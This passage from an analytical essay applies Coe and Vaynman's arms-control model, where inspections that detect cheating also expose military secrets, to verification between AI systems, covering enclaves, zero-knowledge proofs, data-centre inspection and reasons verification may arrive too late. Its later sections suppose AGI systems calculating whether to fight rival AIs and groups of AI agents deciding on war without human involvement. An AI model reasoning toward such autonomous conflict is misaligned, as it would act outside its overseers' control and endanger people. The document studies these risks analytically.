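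### What inspection gives away

States' long experience of trying to verify things about each other is mostly discouraging. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that the inspections needed to detect cheating also reveal facts that would help the other side win a war. For example, inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

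In their model, state B could secretly build arms, and state A offers it better terms in exchange for not doing so. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that B's effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, G is how much better off B would be with the new arms than if A caught and punished it, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight B gives to the next period. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

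Suppose S is 1, G is 6, k is 0.1, λ is 10%, and B hardly discounts the future. B will comply only if A has at least a 44% chance of detecting an unfinished effort. If A's spies have only a 20% chance, the deal needs inspections. But inspections may also improve A's prospects in a war, and if A would then rather attack than keep the deal, B cannot safely let the inspectors in. When every level of inspection is either too weak for A or too revealing for B, no deal is possible.

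Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three very different periods:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it was not hiding weapons programmes, because it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the war of 2003.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would expose weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.
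- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers were limited to weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves could ease this trade-off for facts about an AI system's weights, since they can reveal a single result and nothing else. Arms inspectors had no comparable tools. But these tools do little to hide the location of chips, power lines and cooling systems, which inspectors have to visit to count. A rival could also use a complete list of B's data centres to choose targets. The nearest equivalent to a battleship is a very large data centre, which satellites can photograph without B's permission, although Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement to stronger methods.

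*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology, including AI, will not necessarily make arms control easier, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. An interpretability method good enough to measure B's resolve might also show A how to manipulate B. B might refuse to let A use such a method, even in an enclave, unless B could be sure that the program would measure nothing else.

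The comparison with arms control may make verification between AI systems look too easy. Coe and Vaynman think that arming is not inherently hard to observe if a state gives inspectors enough access, whereas the balance of power and a state's resolve are harder to observe. AI systems trying to avoid a war over mistaken beliefs would have to verify both power and resolve.

### Why verification might not come in time

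Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why AGIs might still fight even if copies, successors and conditional agreements could in theory prevent it. One is strategic pressure early in the development of AGI, when a system could fall behind its rivals while redesigning itself so that they could read it. Suppose system B has a 75% chance of winning a war against system A, but would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. If B proved its strength, it could get a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning without a war. Fighting now is worth 65% of the prize to B, so if its chance of winning would fall below 65% during the redesign, it does better to fight now. A temporary truce would solve this only if B could trust A to stop growing stronger during it.

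AI systems may also become able to attack computer networks before they can verify what a rival discloses. Verification may require secure chips, jointly guarded data centres and a method for reading a rival's goals, none of which an attack needs. Some of these depend on factories and on cooperation between governments, which better software cannot quickly replace. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around hardware-based checks until there is substantial progress on them. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but these methods would reveal the least about an AI system acting without human help.

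The remaining obstacle is that any system may be limited in what it can compute. Clifton and colleagues are thinking mainly of complex AGI civilisations in the far future, whose willingness to fight might depend on too many things to summarise. The only way to find out what such a rival would do might be to simulate it in different hypothetical situations, which would take a lot of computation. A smaller version of the problem could arise with a group of several thousand AI agents that decides whether to fight by discussing it for a day. Proving cryptographically that one such discussion had ended in a particular decision would take almost three years on the same hardware, at the thousandfold overhead that Anchuri and colleagues report. An enclave would avoid most of that overhead, but A would still have to run a separate simulation for every situation that might change the group's decision,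 and it would learn nothing about situations it had not thought of.
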